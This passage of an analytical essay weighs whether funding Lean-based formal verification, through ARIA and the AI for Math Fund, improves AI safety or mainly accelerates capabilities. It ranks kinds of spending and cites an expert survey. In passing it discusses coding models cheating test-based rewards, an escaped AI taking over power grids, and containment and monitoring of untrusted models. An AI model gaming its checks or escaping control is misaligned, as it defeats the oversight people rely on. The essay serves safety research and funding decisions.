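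The tests would need about 20,000 questions for a one-percentage-point difference between two models to be twice its standard error, assuming each model gets about half the questions right and their results are independent. Fewer would be enough if the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same recipe don't produce equally good models. It would be worth testing more than one size of model too, given how little the stronger FoVer graders gained.

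If a company's models improve by ten points a year on a programming test, a one-point gain from training on Lean proofs would equal about five weeks of progress. If ordinary maths would have given 0.8 points for the same computing power, Lean's own contribution would be 0.2 points, or about a week. Ordinary maths is a strong alternative, since rewarding answers to it raised the score of Huan's model on LiveCodeBench by 11 points.

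Training that rewards final answers may become a weaker alternative to Lean training. It only works on problems that have a final answer, and once a model solves nearly all the available ones, it has little left to learn from them. Lean can still check proofs that no person has time to read and no AI grader can judge reliably, so companies can still reward a model for producing them. If companies run short of ordinary problems that are hard enough, Lean training will take less away from other useful training, and even a modest spillover to other skills could be almost entirely a net gain.

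## Do these investments serve safety or mainly speed up AI?

Two of the main funders have said their work could make AI more capable. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, David Dalrymple said leading AI companies are "eager for new, challenging tasks" to train their next models on. He thought a set of tools and examples, such as a verified firewall, "could be invaluable for them". ARIA would make the tools open source so the companies could use them to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this "a win-win", because the tools become more useful as models get better at using them.

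When Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund, Renaissance's chief executive, Tom Kalil, said that bringing AI and mathematics together could advance mathematics, "the reasoning capability of AI systems" and the production of verifiable code. Making AI more capable is therefore compatible with the fund's goals, but ARIA's programme is supposed to make AI safer, so ARIA has more to explain if its work has the same effect.

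### Speeding up defence more than danger

The usual argument for this spending is differential progress, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose that AI able to break into most power grids is three years away, and that grids able to withstand it are four years away. The grids would be exposed for a year. A grant that brings the secure grids forward by six months and the dangerous AI forward by one month would cut this to seven months, making people safer even though it also sped up AI.

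But that month is also lost for everything else that has to be ready, such as new laws and research into making models honest. A funder who considers only power grids will overlook this lost time.

ARIA's best argument is that AI companies will train their models with or without its tools. They often reward coding models for passing tests, which Dalrymple considers much easier to cheat than proofs. If companies use ARIA's tools to reward proofs instead, they might do the same amount of training but end up with models whose work people can check. The public experiments slightly support this argument, since they offer little evidence that training on Lean makes a model better at unrelated work.

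Some people who worry about AI risk objected to the AI for Math Fund as soon as it was announced. Their best argument is that the gain in capability is immediate, while the gain in safety depends on several other things going right. Steve Omohundro noted in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that many AI provers were already training on Lean's open library. He welcomed this because he expected better provers to make many safety applications possible. But a better prover does not provide the accurate world model, good specification or willing company that a gatekeeper for a power grid also needs.

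One critic also expected the fund to draw mathematicians into making AI more capable, especially those who had thought least about the risks. This is plausible and could matter more than the money, because good mathematicians are harder to replace than a few million dollars.

A more general worry is that making more work checkable could help capabilities research more than alignment. Machines can already check much of what makes AI more powerful, such as whether a program runs faster or a model gets a higher score, but people have to judge whether a model's values are good, and they may judge wrongly. I think this objection is weaker for proof checkers than for most tools, because companies can measure speed and test scores without them. Proof checkers let machines check theorems and some security properties, and safety researchers need those checks too.

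Defenders of the fund replied that mathematical ability seems less dangerous than most other AI abilities, particularly programming. That is probably true, but it only shows that a donor could fund something more dangerous. They also said that the other plans for controlling superhuman AI are just as speculative, but that isn't a reason to fund this one. The critic had a better suggestion, which was to build the safety tools first and add AI's abilities when they arrive. ARIA did something close to this when it moved its machine-learning money into tools.

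### Would companies have built the tools anyway?

Funders can also reply that companies would have improved provers without their money. The fund's two rounds and Alex Gerko's separate gift come to about $41.5 million, while Axiom raised almost five times as much in a single round. Donations this small are unlikely to determine when AI learns to write proofs.

If a company would have built the same tool anyway, funding it does less harm but also less good. Suppose a grant pays for a tool that a company would otherwise have released three months later. The funder is responsible for three months of safer software and three months of faster AI. If the tool does more harm than good, so does releasing it three months early. Funding a harmful tool could do net good, or funding a beneficial one net harm, only if the company would otherwise have built something different, such as a prover that it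 kept to itself.

Comparing the amounts of funding can also be misleading. Miranda notes that Harmonic and Axiom were both built on Lean from the start, so their investors relied on tools that other people had already paid for. A dollar spent on Lean or mathlib may therefore affect AI progress more than a dollar invested in one company, whether that effect is good or bad.

ARIA's two arguments are hard to reconcile. It gave up on training its own AI because it expected the abilities it wanted to arrive "by default", which suggests that its funding would do little to bring them about. But if its tools are invaluable to AI companies, those companies must be getting something they would otherwise lack. On the most charitable reading, models will learn to prove ordinary theorems anyway, but will need ARIA's tools to learn to prove things about power grids and other physical systems. That fairly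 narrow ability would have an obvious use in safety, but ARIA would also be responsible for any misuse of it.

Both funders try to avoid paying for what would happen anyway. The AI for Math Fund asked for projects that were "unlikely to occur under business-as-usual conditions", and Ammann's thesis gives a similar test for ARIA's programmes. Such judgments go out of date quickly. In 2025 the fund's grant to EPFL for tools that formalise whole documents could easily have passed this test. By November 2026 Axiom had formalised the entire Stacks Project in Lean. Others can now do this kind of work, but the grant may still be worthwhile because EPFL's tools will be open to everyone.

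### What companies neglect

Companies will pay for proofs that protect their own products. Amazon, for example, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Companies have less reason to pay for proofs that mostly benefit others.

The blog post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes secure infrastructure as a public good. An electricity company that secures its network also protects hospitals and shops, but it can't charge them for the full value of that protection. At best, it will buy enough security to deal with the attackers it expects. The post argues that the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify "arbitrarily paranoid amounts of hardening". It would be harder for a model that had escaped from its developers to take over if the power grid were more secure than ordinary threats justify.

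The same applies to the software that people would use to contain an AI. A researcher who works on this told the post's author that "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". Almost everyone who runs a server depends on SSH, so no single company has to pay for proving it secure.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives a more expensive example. It proposes data centres that could protect a model's weights from the most capable government hackers. The data centres would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and formally verify the protocols that connect the parts. A company has its own reasons to prevent theft, but this design also limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed. A company that wants to release new products every few weeks is unlikely to accept these limits unless a government or a large customer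 insists.

### Ranking the kinds of spending

These investments differ too much to judge as a group. The ranking below starts with the spending that seems likely to add the most safety for the least acceleration. It is a judgment, since nobody has measured either effect.

| Rank | Kind of spending | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified critical software | Attackers easily get round the verified parts, or hardly anyone installs the software |
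| 2 | Specification auditing | Companies mainly use the auditing tools to produce training tasks |
| 3 | Checker hardening | Companies stop reporting the bugs they find, which would make public work more valuable |
| 4 | General libraries | Donors pay mainly for definitions that safety work needs |
| 5 | Problem sets for training | Funders keep the problems private and use them only as tests |

Verified critical software comes first because it can protect people even if the rest of the agenda fails. The published proofs could help train models, as Dalrymple hopes, but a few verified programs would add little to the training data companies already have.

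But the answer depends partly on which software is verified. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL that ARIA funds through its cybersecurity call. Keystone aims to verify the software that runs language models for customers. A flaw in that software could let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments rely on, or leak one customer's data to another whose queries run on the same chip. Fixing such flaws protects users, but it also gives AI companies a more reliable product, a side effect that verifying a water system's controls doesn't have.

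Specification auditing comes second because safety depends on correct statements much more than training does, as AlphaProof's success with mistranslated problems suggests. It ranks below verified software partly because nobody has shown that auditing tools work on large specifications. These tools also risk speeding up AI, because companies are short of good specifications to train models on and a tool that could approve specifications automatically would help supply them. Funders could reduce this risk by focusing on tools that help a person understand a specification.

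Every use of proofs depends on a sound checker, but checker hardening ranks third because AI companies need it too, and OpenAI already reports bugs to Lean's developers. A donor who pays for more bug hunting will often find bugs that a company would have found a little later. A grant to prove a whole kernel correct would deserve a higher rank, because that work takes years and a company can manage without it by fixing bugs as they appear.

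General libraries greatly help both safety and AI development, since outsiders use mathlib to check AI's work and companies use it to train their models. Axiom already pays for a lot of pure mathematics. Safety researchers are more likely to need definitions from subjects such as probability, game theory and computer networks. Better definitions would also make it easier to train AI in those subjects, but at least its new skills would be relevant to safety.

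Problem sets come last because their main purpose is to give models something to learn. *What's the deal with evals* argues that even tests of dangerous abilities have "steep capabilities externalities", since every new chart gives AI companies another score to raise. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, which works on formal verification, calls for benchmarks that reveal which kinds of proof improve simply because models get bigger and which need extra training signals. Such benchmarks would be hard to use only for safety, because the results that show a water company which proofs it could soon expect from AI would also show an AI company what to train on next.

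*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests withholding part of a system's specification from its developers and testing the finished system against that part, which would keep some of the benefit without the drawback. The developers couldn't train on requirements they had never seen, and the test would show whether they had built something safe or had merely satisfied the requirements they were given.

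### Should the tools be open?

Under Ammann's thesis, ARIA's tools are open source or permissively licensed by default, but some applications can contain proprietary parts because commercial products may spread faster. The obvious objection to open release is that even the least careful AI companies can use the tools.

Restricting these tools would do more harm to safety than leaving them open. The largest companies could build their own versions, so a restriction would mostly affect small companies and outsiders. If only Anthropic had been able to run Lean, everyone else would have had to take its word for the Riemann proof.

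Checkers and auditing tools should be open, along with the definitions behind any safety claim. Secrecy makes more sense for test problems and for exploits of flaws that developers haven't fixed yet. It may also make sense for AI models that are unusually good at finding security flaws, because attackers could use them immediately, while defenders need time to repair what the models find. ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning work it planned to keep secret, so nearly everything it pays for now should be open.

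### Does verification let companies deploy AI faster?

Ammann hopes these investments will let people trust AI in areas where a person now has to oversee every step. She expects AI to work faster and on larger systems than people could alone. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's cybersecurity call on the same idea: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

Better proof tools can make each AI action safer and still increase the total harm. Suppose an AI makes 100 changes a day to the software that runs a power grid, and 1% of them cause a fault, or one fault a day. If proofs cut the rate to 0.1%, and the company responds by letting the AI make 2,000 changes a day, there will be two faults a day. The company also gets twenty times as many changes, which may justify the extra fault if faults are minor, but not if one of them can black out a city.

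Whether verification helps depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have used the AI's work unchecked, a proof is a clear improvement. If it would have kept a human reviewer, it loses a person who might have noticed that the specification omitted hospitals. If it would not have used AI at all, all the risk from using AI is new.

Ordinary software is often closest to the first case, because many companies will use AI-written code whether or not it comes with proofs. Power grids and medical devices are more often like the other two, because their operators are more cautious and mistakes have worse consequences. So the argument for faster deployment is strongest in cybersecurity, where ARIA now spends its applications funding, and weaker for the physical systems it hopes to return to.

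Ammann recognizes part of this problem and wants researchers to study whether institutions can adopt this technology without losing the channels through which people hold them accountable. A company that replaces its engineers with an AI and a proof checker also loses the people who might have refused to carry out a bad order, and more reliable proofs don't make up for that loss.

### Could the money do more elsewhere?

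The best evidence on this is a survey that counts against formal verification, but less than it first appears. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security that they knew about. One score out of five measured how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm. The other measured whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The team then multiplied the average scores:

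| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 15 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 44 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 | 54 |

The samples are small. Eleven people rated formal verification, nine rated oversight, and only four rated each of the other two areas. The experts also answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI had made proofs much easier to produce.

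The survey also asked about verifying AI systems, which many supporters of verified software don't want to do. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls proving things about the model itself "a nonstarter". Access control is closer to what ARIA now funds. The experts surveyed thought it very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Nobody has repeated the survey since, but if AI has raised access control's tractability score from 2.75 to 4.25, the product of its scores would rise to about 20.2, level with the area in third place.

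More recent advice also favours securing the software around AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda, and expects coding agents to make it practical for systems that were previously too expensive to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current techniques can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced models will behave, but it lists proofs about AI-written code and containment as promising.

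In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepts verified software as part of a portfolio of safety work, but not as a substitute for the rest. This seems right, because proving that SSH is secure doesn't show whether a model is deceiving its developers. Monitoring and tests for deception would still need money.

How much this funding takes away from other safety work also depends on who provides it. XTX's philanthropy focuses on mathematics, so if Gerko hadn't supported Lean and mathlib, he would probably have given the money to other mathematical projects. ARIA set aside its £59 million for safer AI and could have spent it on other ways of achieving that. Whoever pays, the work needs skilled people, who are scarce. A researcher who had worked on both formal verification and alignment argued in 2021 that most altruistic people who were good enough to work on formal verification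 would do more good in alignment. That argument is weaker now that AI writes most of the proofs, but people who can write a good specification are still rare, and alignment researchers need them too.
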